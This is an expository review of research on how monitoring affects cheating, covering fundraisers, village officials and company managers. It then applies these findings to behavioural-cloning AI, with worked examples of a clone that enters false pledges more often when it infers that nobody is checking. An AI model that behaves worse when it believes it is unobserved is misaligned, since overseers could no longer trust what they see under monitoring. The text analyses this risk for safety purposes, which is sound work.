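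Someone with very poor impulse control has a *d* close to zero and gives little thought to dismissal. Only the prompt penalty, the weekly deduction, deters such a person, so they should cheat more when it is removed. The value of the job should make little difference.

The deduction alone is a weak deterrent. When 10% of pledges are checked, an invented pledge still earns 90% of the bonus on average, so ending the checks raises the gain by only about a ninth. A rational cheater who responds strongly must therefore have feared dismissal or overestimated how common checks were.

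The bonus also affects how workers behave. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a later experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. It found that paying people according to how they performed relative to their colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage.

### Who cheated more and who did not

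Most of the fundraisers hardly cheated. Even at Site D, where the noticed rate was zero, the median employee averaged 0.33 suspicious pledges a week. The employee at the 80th percentile averaged 3.0, and the one at the 95th averaged 9.8. Since the company phoned back only a quarter of donors, the last figure implies nearly 40 suspicious pledges a week in all. A system trained on the site's pooled records would learn roughly the site average, though few of the people who worked there were close to it.

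Nagin and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of employees behaved roughly as rational cheaters and another substantial fraction did not respond. The size of each group is hard to establish because a single week's increase in suspicious pledges is poor evidence that someone is a rational cheater. At Site D, 16 of the 39 surveyed employees had more suspicious pledges in week 62 than in week 61, but so did 9 of the 27 at Site C, where there was nothing new to respond to.

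In the survey, employees said whether the company cared about their well-being, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among those with a better-than-median opinion of the company, each unreported suspicious pledge in week 61 was associated with 0.89 more in week 62. Among those with a worse opinion, it was associated with 1.60 more. The 79% difference is in how strongly the two groups responded to unreported pledges, although MIT Sloan Management Review describes it as a difference in how many bad calls they made.

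This fits the conscience account if people feel worse about cheating an employer who treats them fairly. The experiment cannot have lowered anyone's opinion of the company, because the survey came first. But opinions were not assigned at random, and people who were already cheating may have talked themselves into a low opinion. Employees with a good opinion of the company might also just have wanted to keep their jobs, which would fit the rational-cheater account equally well.

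To test this, Nagin and colleagues asked employees how hard it would be to find an equivalent job and used census data to estimate what each could earn locally. Employees with good alternatives responded less to the missing reports, though they should have responded most if fear of losing a good job were the main restraint. The figure was 0.73 for those who thought an equivalent job would be easy to find and 1.31 for those who thought it would be difficult. The census estimates gave a similar result: employees who could expect to earn little elsewhere responded 37% more strongly.

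The researchers suggest that some employees expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor impulse control, which also led them to cheat. They call this highly speculative. People with few alternatives may also have needed the bonus more, which the rational-cheater model leaves out. Or the job may have been worth about the same to all the employees, since they had all chosen it and the company paid about what they could earn elsewhere. That could explain why good alternatives made no difference, but not a difference opposite to the one the model predicts. The model predicts the rise in cheating well, but not whose cheating would rise most.

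Conscience may also have had less effect in this workplace than it does elsewhere. Turnover was high, employees spoke to each donor once, and they had little connection with the charities. Nurses and accountants often have closer ties to the people they could harm.

### Whether checking makes people less willing

People who take checks as a sign of distrust may do less of what they would have done voluntarily, an effect the company's experiment could not measure. Falk and Kosfeld, in *Distrust*, tested this in a laboratory by pairing participants whose interests conflicted. One of each pair could impose a minimum level of performance before the other decided how much to do. Imposing a minimum reduced the other person's motivation to perform well, which economists call a *hidden cost of control*. Most participants who could have imposed a minimum chose not to.

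Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found that these were usually smaller than the benefits of control. They then ran a version in which 228 more participants received a flat fee whatever they decided, and the hidden costs outweighed the benefits. People may resent control more when a choice is hypothetical than when real money depends on it.

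We can learn little about this from the fundraising experiment. Employees did not know that the company was checking more, so they could not resent it. Those who might have behaved better with fewer checks may have been the honest ones, who already cheated so little that they had almost no room to improve. The researchers counted invented pledges but did not measure effort.

Research offers little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 samples. They found no relationship between monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources, among monitored employees (0.09). This small correlation could arise because employers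 monitor more where they already have problems. In another meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance.

These averages combine very different kinds of monitoring, and some experiments do find a benefit. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, studied 113 people in northern Kenya who photographed and described grazing land with a phone app. The project paid them for each submission, up to ten a day, regardless of quality. A manager phoned some of them every five days to say how many submissions had arrived. Others received the same call but also heard how many were poor.

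Neither pay nor the conditions for dismissal changed, and the project used the same technology to review the work. Quality still improved more among workers who were told about their poor submissions, even in respects the manager had not mentioned. Jensen and colleagues attribute this to greater job satisfaction, whereas the hidden-costs argument implies the opposite. More noticeable checking led to better work here, which fits with the fundraising company finding more cheating after it made checking less noticeable. But the effect of monitoring may depend on the person. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study of Liberian truckers in which closer monitoring worsened the performance of those who had been doing well.

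The explanation people receive can matter as much as the monitoring. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly varied both in an online labour market and found that surveillance had no significant effect on average. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that, among the experiment's 434 remote workers, less productive people who had to keep the surveillance software running without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off.

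More productive people who could turn off the surveillance, but were not told why, also produced about 17% less than those who stayed under surveillance. The missing explanation seems to have caused at least part of this second drop, although it looks like shirking by people who know that nobody is watching. The fundraisers at Site D could not have reacted to a missing explanation, because nobody had told them that anything had changed.

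## When checks on officials and company managers changed

The fundraisers' main way to cheat was to invent a pledge, but people who control a budget or a company can also steal, give jobs to relatives, expand the organisation for their own benefit, or avoid difficult work. We can therefore know that such people behave worse without checks and still not know which form their misconduct will take. Research on Indonesian village officials and American company managers has measured several of these forms at once.

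### Road projects in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. The typical grant, about $8,800, was larger than a village's ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the sand, rocks and gravel, hired the workers, and accounted for the money at public meetings. A dishonest team could agree with a supplier to bill for more rock than arrived, or charge the project for neighbours who had worked unpaid.

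The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken picked some subdistricts at random, and officials in their villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come. This gave 283 villages a near-certain audit and left 325 at the usual 4%. He picked whole subdistricts because officials who heard that auditors were coming to a neighbouring village might have expected a visit too. During construction, auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict to show that the threat was real.

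The auditors also promised to present their findings at an open village meeting. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, but an official caught stealing might have to return the money publicly or lose the next election. Unlike the fundraisers, these officials were explicitly told about the change, so the experiment directly altered how much monitoring they perceived.

To measure theft independently of the auditors, Olken sent engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes, each 40 cm square, at random points along each road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. They used these depths and the road's length and width to estimate the quantity of each material. Surveyors collected prices from local suppliers and asked workers what the project had paid them. *Missing spending* is the difference between what the village said the road cost and what the engineers estimated it had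 cost, as a share of the total.

Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any, so Olken had four 60-metre test roads built with carefully measured materials to find out how much is normally lost. The villagers did not hear about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, so officials had no reason to prepare for it. This made it similar to the covert observation in hospitals, except that the engineers measured what people had done months earlier.

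### How much the audits helped

In ordinary villages, 27.7% of spending on the main materials and unskilled labour for the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. The difference was 8.5 percentage points, or 9.1 points when Olken included extra structures such as culverts and retaining walls. In one version of the analysis, the difference for the roads alone was only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. Olken's overall estimate is about eight points. The percentages missing are less certain than the difference between them, because they depend on how much material the test roads lost.

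Villages that the auditors visited during construction did about as well as those still waiting for a visit. This suggests that officials stole less because they expected an audit, and that the auditors' corrections had little effect. Officials in ordinary villages would probably have stolen more with no checks at all, because they still faced a small chance of an audit and had to explain their spending at meetings that a researcher attended.

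Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew they would be audited. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. For example, half of the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 17% had too few receipts. Such findings are embarrassing but rarely prove theft, so officials could be sure of an audit and still think punishment unlikely. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages would fall to about 6%.

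### Misconduct that the auditors did not check

The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but did not ask whether the workers were related to the officials. Olken's team asked about this in a survey of 3,386 households. About 30% of the households had someone who worked for pay on the road. Relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have such work in audited villages than in unaudited ones. For relatives of village government officials, the increase was about 8 points.

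Officials may have turned to favouritism because theft had become riskier, as a rational cheater would. But an official who expects an audit also has an honest reason to hire relatives, who may work harder or be easier to trust. If that were the reason, audits should also have led officials to hire more villagers with many social connections, who should also be easier to hold to their word. Olken found no significant increase in hiring among them. Officials' relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence for favouritism suggestive but far from conclusive.

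Even if the extra hiring was corrupt, it did not cancel out the benefit of the audits. The engineers found that more of the money had gone into the roads, and a relative who takes a job may still do the work. Olken treats such jobs as a less desirable substitute for stolen money. A check can move some misconduct into areas it does not cover, so a fall in the misconduct it measures may overstate the improvement.

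The way officials stole also fits this explanation. Even in ordinary villages, the prices they reported were almost exactly right, and all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. An auditor can compare the price of gravel with what other suppliers charge, but has to dig up the road to measure how much gravel is in it.

In a separate experiment, Olken had hundreds of invitations to the public spending meetings sent in randomly chosen villages. Attendance rose by about 40%. Missing spending on labour fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but missing spending on materials did not fall. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own wages, while nobody had as strong a personal reason to check the materials. Materials made up most of the cost, so the meetings had little effect on total missing spending.

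In some villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. When schools distributed the forms, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, though not every version of this estimate is statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads gave the forms to people who were likely to approve of the project. The comments therefore made the villages where more money was missing look better.

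### What the officials' records would contain

A developer who wanted software to manage such projects might train it on the orders, ledgers, payrolls and reports of officials who expected an audit. These records would show a team that paid normal prices and spent its whole budget. The records of a team that stole a quarter of the money would look much the same, because every village had to account for the full grant. Neither set would include the quantity of rock in the road.

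Audited villages with better paperwork had less money missing, by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation on the auditors' administrative checklist. A behavioural clone would learn to reproduce the reports without learning how their quality relates to theft. If officials had usually reported the budgeted quantities, whatever the supplier delivered, the clone might do the same. It would then submit false reports when a delivery was short, even though it had nothing to gain.

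Favouritism is harder to trace because a payroll lists workers' names but may not show their family ties. If other records did, the software could learn to favour the official's relatives. It might learn this more strongly from audited villages, where officials hired relatives more often. A developer who chose those villages because their officials stole less would get software that handles money more honestly but might hire less fairly.

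### Two views of unchecked managers

Company managers have more freedom than village officials, and economists disagree about how they use it. One view is that they build empires. Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers have reasons to make their firms larger than is good for shareholders. A larger firm gives them more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior posts they can promote people into. His theory concerns *free cash flow*, the money left over once a firm has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers may prefer to spend it.

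Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After 1973, higher prices brought oil companies a lot of cash, and by the late 1970s the industry had more capacity than it needed. Managers continued to spend heavily on exploration, although estimates of its value ranged from under 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar invested. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen acknowledged that bad luck contributed to the losses on such purchases.

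Jensen was interested in the *hostile takeover* as a check on managers. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys control of a firm against its managers' wishes and can then replace them. The threat alone can be enough to change how managers behave. When the oil companies Phillips and Unocal faced takeover, for example, they cut spending and returned money to shareholders. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) describes Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and shareholders as the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

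The other view is that managers who have little to fear mostly want an easier time. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. On this view, a manager no longer threatened by takeover would start fewer new ventures and put off closing old plants, because both involve difficult work.

### Firms that state laws protected from takeover

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested these views using laws that 30 US states passed between 1985 and 1991. Under these *business combination laws*, someone who bought a large stake in a firm without its board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with it or selling its assets. Buyers in the 1980s often planned to pay for a takeover by selling parts of the firm, so the delay made such deals much harder to finance.

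Each law applied to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were. Many firms operate outside the state where they are incorporated, so researchers can estimate a law's effect by comparing plants in the same place. For example, two plants in New York might belong to firms incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and California, which passed none. Both plants face the same local economy, but only the Delaware firm's managers have new protection. If wages then rose by 5% at the Delaware firm's plant and by 4% at the other, the estimated effect of the law would be one percentage point.

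Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Bertrand and Mullainathan applied it to census records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, with more than 220,000 yearly observations.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | Up 1.3% |
| Average pay in head offices and other support offices | Up about 4% |
| Chance that a firm closed or sold a plant in a given year (usually 9%) | Down 2.5 points |
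| Chance that a plant was newly built or bought in a given year (usually 6–7%) | Down 1.9 points |
| Plant's productivity ranking within its industry | Down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital (usually 21%) | Down 0.8 points |
| Number of plants, total employment and output | No significant change |

The protected firms opened fewer plants and closed fewer, and their size hardly changed. On Jensen's account, they should have opened more plants and grown. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that managers wanted to avoid layoffs, arguments with unions and the work of entering a new business. Managers may have raised pay to keep peace with employees. The higher pay did not make the plants more productive, as it might have if better-treated employees had worked harder or stayed longer.

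The one sign of empire-building was that staff numbers in head offices and other support offices rose by around a tenth. These managers apparently wanted more well-paid colleagues nearby but did not want more factories.

The statistics do not establish the managers' motives. Managers who avoided new projects because a failure would expose a lack of ability could have produced the same figures as managers who wanted a quiet life. The wage result is also fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included only states that eventually passed a law.

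Jensen could be right about some managers, and Bertrand and Mullainathan about others. Jensen's theory concerns firms with plenty of cash and few good ways to use it, while the plant records show average behaviour across manufacturing. Bertrand and Mullainathan also point out that studies of acquisitions are likely to find empire-builders, because managers who avoid acquisitions do not appear in them. Jensen allowed that managers might waste spare cash on inefficiency inside the firm, which is close to the quiet life.

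### Whether the laws changed the threat of takeover

The Indonesian comparison is stronger because Olken assigned the audits at random, whereas state legislatures passed the takeover laws, often at the request of a single company. Executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law. Bertrand and Mullainathan found this reassuring because a law written for one firm is unlikely to reflect the prospects of the other firms it covers. But such a law does respond to the situation of the firm that asked for it.

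An earlier set of laws had given firms in 38 states strong protection against takeovers until the Supreme Court effectively invalidated them in 1982. Takeovers were therefore very difficult during much of the supposedly unprotected period in the plant records. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, argue that this and other legal details can change the results. The earlier laws cannot explain the whole finding, because Bertrand and Mullainathan also ran their main tests on the years from 1987 onwards and obtained similar, mostly smaller, estimates.

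Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven measures from company accounts that earlier research had linked to the business combination laws. After they allowed for other laws, court decisions and the firms that had lobbied, four of the links were no longer statistically significant. They still think some of the laws mattered, and they kept their main argument in the published article, *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018).

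A more basic objection is that managers already had a better defence. A *poison pill* lets a board issue new shares to every shareholder except the bidder, which makes the takeover too expensive. Delaware's highest court approved poison pills in 1985. A board can adopt one within a day, so a firm without a pill can wait until a bidder appears and still be protected. Legal scholars call this possibility a *shadow pill*. If it was enough to deter bidders, the later laws added little. Karpoff and Wittry reply that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, so a law could still protect them further.

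Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, also raises a statistical problem. Because states acted in different years, the standard method sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms that have had protection for years. Suppose one firm gained protection in 1985 and its productivity is still falling in 1989, when a second firm gains protection. Using the first firm as the benchmark would hide part of the law's effect on the second, and such comparisons can even reverse the sign of an estimate. Baker used newer methods that avoid this problem and found little evidence that the laws had consistent effects on the measures Karpoff and Wittry had examined.

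Neither reanalysis covered wages, plant openings or plant closures, so the central evidence for the quiet life has not had the same scrutiny. One weakness in that evidence is that plant openings were unusually high in the year before a law passed, which is hard to explain if the law was the only thing that changed. Researchers still use takeover laws as evidence. For example, *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) studies state laws that endorsed the poison pill, on the grounds that these laws strengthened the pill even for firms that had not adopted one.

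If the critics are right, managers did not become much safer when the laws passed, so the plant records provide little evidence of how managers behave when they feel safe. That would weaken the case that unchecked managers prefer a quiet life, but it would not show that they build empires or that they behave well.

### What a manager's records would leave out

Software could be trained on the emails, meetings and approvals of a manager who fears a takeover. Those records might show the manager closing a failing plant, starting a new one and bargaining hard over pay, but they would not show what the same manager would do once the threat had gone. Jensen's oil executives and the managers in the plant records seem to have used their freedom in nearly opposite ways, yet both might behave alike under pressure. An imitation of the oil executives might also try to expand what it controls, which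 bears on whether a faithful imitation is safe.

Expansion would at least be easy to recognise in later records, because buying another company leaves contracts, announcements and a record of a large payment. A manager who puts off closing a plant may leave no record of the delay. A behavioural clone would learn this reluctance only indirectly, from how rarely the manager closes anything. Someone who reviewed the imitation's decisions one at a time might find each reasonable and never ask about the decisions it had not made.

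A firm with 12 plants would close or sell about one a year at the usual rate, and about three every four years at the lower rate that Bertrand and Mullainathan found after the laws passed. A developer could not tell the two rates apart using one year of one manager's records. The estimated fall in productivity was also largest two or more years after a law passed, so a developer who recorded only the first few months might miss most of the change.

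## A worked example: imitating the call-centre fundraisers

A company could train a clone on recordings of the fundraisers' calls and the pledges they entered afterwards. The clone's behaviour would depend on which weeks the recordings cover and whether anything in them shows that employees expected checks. A simplified version of the call centre is enough to work out each case exactly.

The experiment's results, rounded and treated as chances per pledge, suggest that 2% of pledges are false when employees expect checks and 5% when they do not. Every other number in the example is hypothetical. A *checked week* is one in which employees expect checks, and an *unchecked week* is one in which they expect none, whether or not the company actually checks. The example assumes that a recording shows whether the donor really pledged.

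The employees' conduct can be written as

p(action | situation, watched)

The vertical bar means "given", so this is the probability of an action given the situation and whether the employee expects a check. The action is entering a genuine or false pledge, and the situation is everything the recording shows up to that moment. The probability of a false pledge is 0.02 if "watched" is yes and 0.05 if it is no. Unless the recording contains a monitoring cue, a behavioural clone can estimate only p(action | situation).

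### Records from checked weeks only

Suppose the company has 10,000 pledges from checked weeks, and 200 of them are false. The clone learns a rate of 2%. If nothing in its input changes when checking stops, it will go on entering false pledges 2% of the time, keeping the restraint that employees showed while they were being checked.

The recordings contain no information about unchecked weeks, though. Let *u* be the chance that an employee enters a false pledge in an unchecked week. For any value of *u* between 0 and 1, the probability of this exact series of pledges is

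0.02^200 × 0.98^9,800

This does not depend on *u*, because none of the pledges came from an unchecked week. The recordings are equally consistent with employees who never cheat in unchecked weeks and employees who invent every pledge in those weeks. A million more pledges from checked weeks would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about *u*.

Any estimate of *u* must therefore come from what the learner assumed beforehand. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that employees behave the same in every week and a 20% probability that they cheat at 5% when unchecked. Both hypotheses predict 2% cheating in checked weeks, so the recordings cannot change these probabilities. The learner's estimate for unchecked weeks stays at 2.6% however many recordings it receives.

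A neural network's design and earlier training have a similar effect, though the network has no such list of hypotheses. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses the term *inductive biases* for the factors that lead a learner to favour one solution when many fit the data.

These biases can be quite arbitrary. Suppose a banner announcing checks appears on the screen in every recording, and the clone is a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. It adds a base score to a banner score and converts the total into a probability. A total of about −3.9 corresponds to 2%, and the recordings determine only this total. How training divides it between the two scores depends on the numbers that the programmer chose to represent the banner. If both scores start at zero and training adjusts them in small steps, the results are:

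| Code for banner present | Code for banner absent | False pledges with banner | False pledges without banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 12.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 2% | 50% |

In the first row, the banner score is always multiplied by zero during training, so it never changes and the base score makes up the whole total. In the second, training changes both scores equally, to about −1.95 each. When the banner disappears, only the base score remains, which gives 12.5%. In the third, the banner score changes sign when the banner disappears and cancels the base score, which leaves even odds. The three models fit the recordings equally well, but their predictions for unchecked weeks are unrelated to how the fundraisers behaved in those weeks.

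A large network is much harder to analyse, but the recordings still don't determine how it will behave when unchecked. Machine learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes it as models reaching similar accuracy in validation but differing substantially on unfamiliar data, and notes that results can vary significantly between copies of one model that started from different random numbers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), good results in training can carry over to new conditions only if those conditions are related in some way to the training conditions. In the call centre, someone would have to know how checked and unchecked conduct are related, and the recordings can't show that.

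Records from checked weeks can therefore support two of the three predictions. The clone stays restrained if its input stays the same, but if a familiar cue disappears, nobody can predict from the recordings what it will do.

### Unlabelled records from both kinds of week

Now suppose that half of the 10,000 pledges come from unchecked weeks and that nothing in the recordings distinguishes them. The checked half contains 100 false pledges and the unchecked half contains 250. The clone sees 350 false pledges in 10,000 similar situations and learns

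0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.5%

The clone will enter false pledges at this rate whether or not anyone checks, so it has no gap, but it behaves worse than checked employees and better than unchecked ones. This is a mild form of the mixed outcome, with the cheating from unchecked weeks spread evenly over all weeks. The rate depends on how many recordings the company happened to collect from each kind of week. If 90% of them had come from checked weeks, the clone would have learned a rate of 2.3%.

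Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the general result, which they call *policy averaging*, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. When a teacher knows something the student cannot see, a student that imitates perfectly learns the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the student. Researchers call the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. The clone here has an imitation gap but no gap between its monitored and unmonitored conduct.

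An average can be much worse than anything the teacher would do. In one of the paper's examples, a player faces four doors. The first needs a code and gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2 points. A student that imitates the teacher picks at random among those three doors and loses two-thirds of a point on average, although it could have gained 1 point by working out the code.

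Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher only where the student could in principle reproduce the teacher's choice, and learn from rewards elsewhere. That would be awkward for anyone who chose imitation to avoid giving the system a reward to maximise. *RAIL* (2026) instead trains the teacher to stop relying on information that the student lacks. In two of its test environments, the student then matched the teacher completely. This works because the teacher is also a machine, but a company cannot retrain its fundraisers to ignore whether anyone is checking.

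### Records with a monitoring cue

Suppose the company has the same mixture of recordings, but a banner appears on the screen only in checked weeks. The clone can now distinguish checked weeks from unchecked ones, so it learns to enter false pledges 2% of the time with the banner and 5% without it. This reproduces the employees' gap of three percentage points and matches the prediction that the imitation shirks.

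A less reliable cue would give the clone a smaller gap. If the banner were correct in only 80% of each kind of week, the clone would learn a rate of 2.6% when the banner is on and 4.4% when it is off. The cue also makes the clone's behaviour easier to control, because the company could leave the banner on permanently and get the 2% rate without checking anything.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On other kinds of question, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, which is roughly the averaging result. The paper then repeated the training with an instruction to speak Spanish attached to the Spanish half. Without the instruction, the resulting model reliably answered in French.

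By analogy, the company could attach a note to every recording from an unchecked week and leave the others unchanged. A clone that never saw the note in deployment should behave as employees do in checked weeks, but it would still have learned how they behave in unchecked ones. In experiments on harmful behaviour, Tan and colleagues found that several other prompts could still bring out a trait they had suppressed this way. An empty office or a message saying that the auditors had gone home might have the same effect as the note.

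### Features that only accompany checking

The banner is a useful cue only if the clone learns to rely on it. Suppose the fundraisers called on behalf of a hospital in every checked week and an animal shelter in every unchecked one. A clone could fit the recordings perfectly by linking the higher rate of false pledges to the shelter instead of the banner. In deployment, it would enter false pledges 5% of the time when calling for the shelter, even under constant checking, and 2% of the time when calling for the hospital, even if nobody checked. This is the mixed outcome again, but nobody would guess the reason from the recordings.

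In the first phase of the real experiment, anything peculiar to Site D likewise accompanied the absence of noticed checks.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how such mistakes arise. In its main example, a model learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it fails to brake. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

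De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and several Atari games by also showing some models the previous action. The models predicted the demonstrators' actions almost perfectly on recordings kept back from training, but those shown the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the actions better than the others did but played worse.

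De Haan and colleagues also cite a test in which models learned to drive in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The usual test on held-back recordings would have ranked the worse driver higher. It would also miss the fundraising clone's mistake, because the held-back recordings would pair the same charities with the same weeks.

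*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem. In one test, a simulated robot ant has to find its way through a maze in a wind that the imitator cannot observe. The wind affects both the ant's compass and the demonstrator's steering. An ordinary imitator learns, for example, to turn right when the compass points east, and then walks into walls when the wind changes. On a large maze, ordinary methods almost never succeeded. The paper's methods, which ignore the compass, averaged 90% of the demonstrator's success rate across all the tests.

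These methods needed a diagram of what causes what to identify the compass as misleading. For the fundraisers, the diagram would have to show that the expectation of a check affects cheating and the name of the charity does not. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a test for whether such a diagram allows successful imitation. In the simplest case, cloning works if the learner can see everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's action. The fundraisers' expectations influenced what they did, so recordings without a cue fail that condition.

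### Two kinds of employee

So far, every employee has cheated at the same rate. The fundraisers did not, so suppose instead that 40% of them enter false pledges 9.5% of the time in unchecked weeks, while the other 60% stay at 2%. The average is still 5%:

0.4 × 9.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 5%

A clone whose only input is the current call will enter false pledges 5% of the time in unchecked weeks, although no employee does so at that rate. But many current systems, including language models, also use a record of what they have done. Such a clone has learned that more false pledges tend to follow a false pledge than a genuine one, because an employee who has just entered a false pledge is more likely to be of the first kind.

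The clone starts an unchecked week with a 40% probability that it is continuing a frequent cheater's work. If its first pledge is false, this probability rises to 76%, and the probability that its next pledge is false rises to 7.7%. If its first 50 pledges are genuine, these probabilities fall to about 1% and 2.1%. Over many separate runs of 200 pledges, about 40% of runs will average 19 false pledges and about 60% will average 4, so few will come close to the overall average of 10.

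This is the most literal form of the mixed outcome, and the company could easily miss it if it inspected only a few runs. If it examined three, there would be a 22% chance that all three were of the honest kind. The company could try to avoid the problem by training only on honest employees, but it cannot identify them from the recordings of checked weeks, because both kinds of employee cheat at a rate of 2% when they expect checks.

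These runs are still faithful to the employees, because the clone produces honest and dishonest weeks in the same proportion as the people it learned from. Nothing outside the clone makes either kind of employee the correct one to imitate.

### When a clone treats its own actions as evidence

A similar process does lead to an error when the clone is uncertain about a fact instead of a personality. Return to the case in which all employees behave alike, half the recordings come from unchecked weeks, and there is no banner. Each recording covers a single week, and the clone can see its own earlier pledges from the same week. It starts with a 50% probability that the week is unchecked, which gives a rate of 3.5%. Suppose its first pledge is false. In the recordings, false pledges are two and a half times as common in unchecked weeks, so the probability that this week is unchecked becomes

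(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 71%

The clone's rate for the next pledge rises to 0.71 × 5% + 0.29 × 2%, or about 4.1%. More false pledges push it higher:

| False pledges in a row | Probability that the week is unchecked, according to the clone | Clone's next rate | Correct next rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4.8% | 3.5% |

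It takes about 30 genuine pledges in a row to cancel the effect of one false pledge.

The calculation is right for someone watching an employee. Employees who enter a false pledge often do so because they have noticed that checks have stopped, so the pledge is evidence of that. But the clone had no information about whether anyone was checking. It entered the false pledge by chance, at a rate of 3.5%, so the pledge is not evidence about the company's checks, and the correct probability is still 50%.

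*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake a *self-delusion*. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

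The correct approach is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, something imposed on the situation from outside. In standard notation, the clone should use p(unchecked | do(false pledge)), which is 50%, and not p(unchecked | false pledge), which is 71%. It can still learn from what happens afterwards. In the call centre, that would mean the weekly reports:

- Treating actions as evidence: p(unchecked | history) ∝ p(unchecked) × p(actions | unchecked) × p(reports | unchecked, actions)
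- Treating actions as interventions: p(unchecked | history) ∝ p(unchecked) × p(reports | unchecked, actions)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The two expressions differ only in the term for the clone's own actions. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error hardly matters when the model's observations are informative enough. A single deduction in a weekly report would prove to the clone that someone was checking, whatever it had done before. A report with no deductions is much weaker evidence, so in an unchecked week the clone's estimate of whether someone is checking could depend mostly on its own actions.

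Without such reports, about half of all long runs would settle near 5% and the other half near 2%, whether or not anyone was checking. The clone would shirk in some checked weeks and show restraint in some unchecked ones. This is a mixed outcome, like the runs with two kinds of employee, but the clone's behaviour would vary by chance, whereas the employees' varied in response to being checked.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The model had learned from an expert who usually chose the best machine. They report three runs in which the model treated its own choices as evidence, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it chose the same inferior machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. In all three runs with the corrected method, the model ended up mostly choosing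 the best machine.

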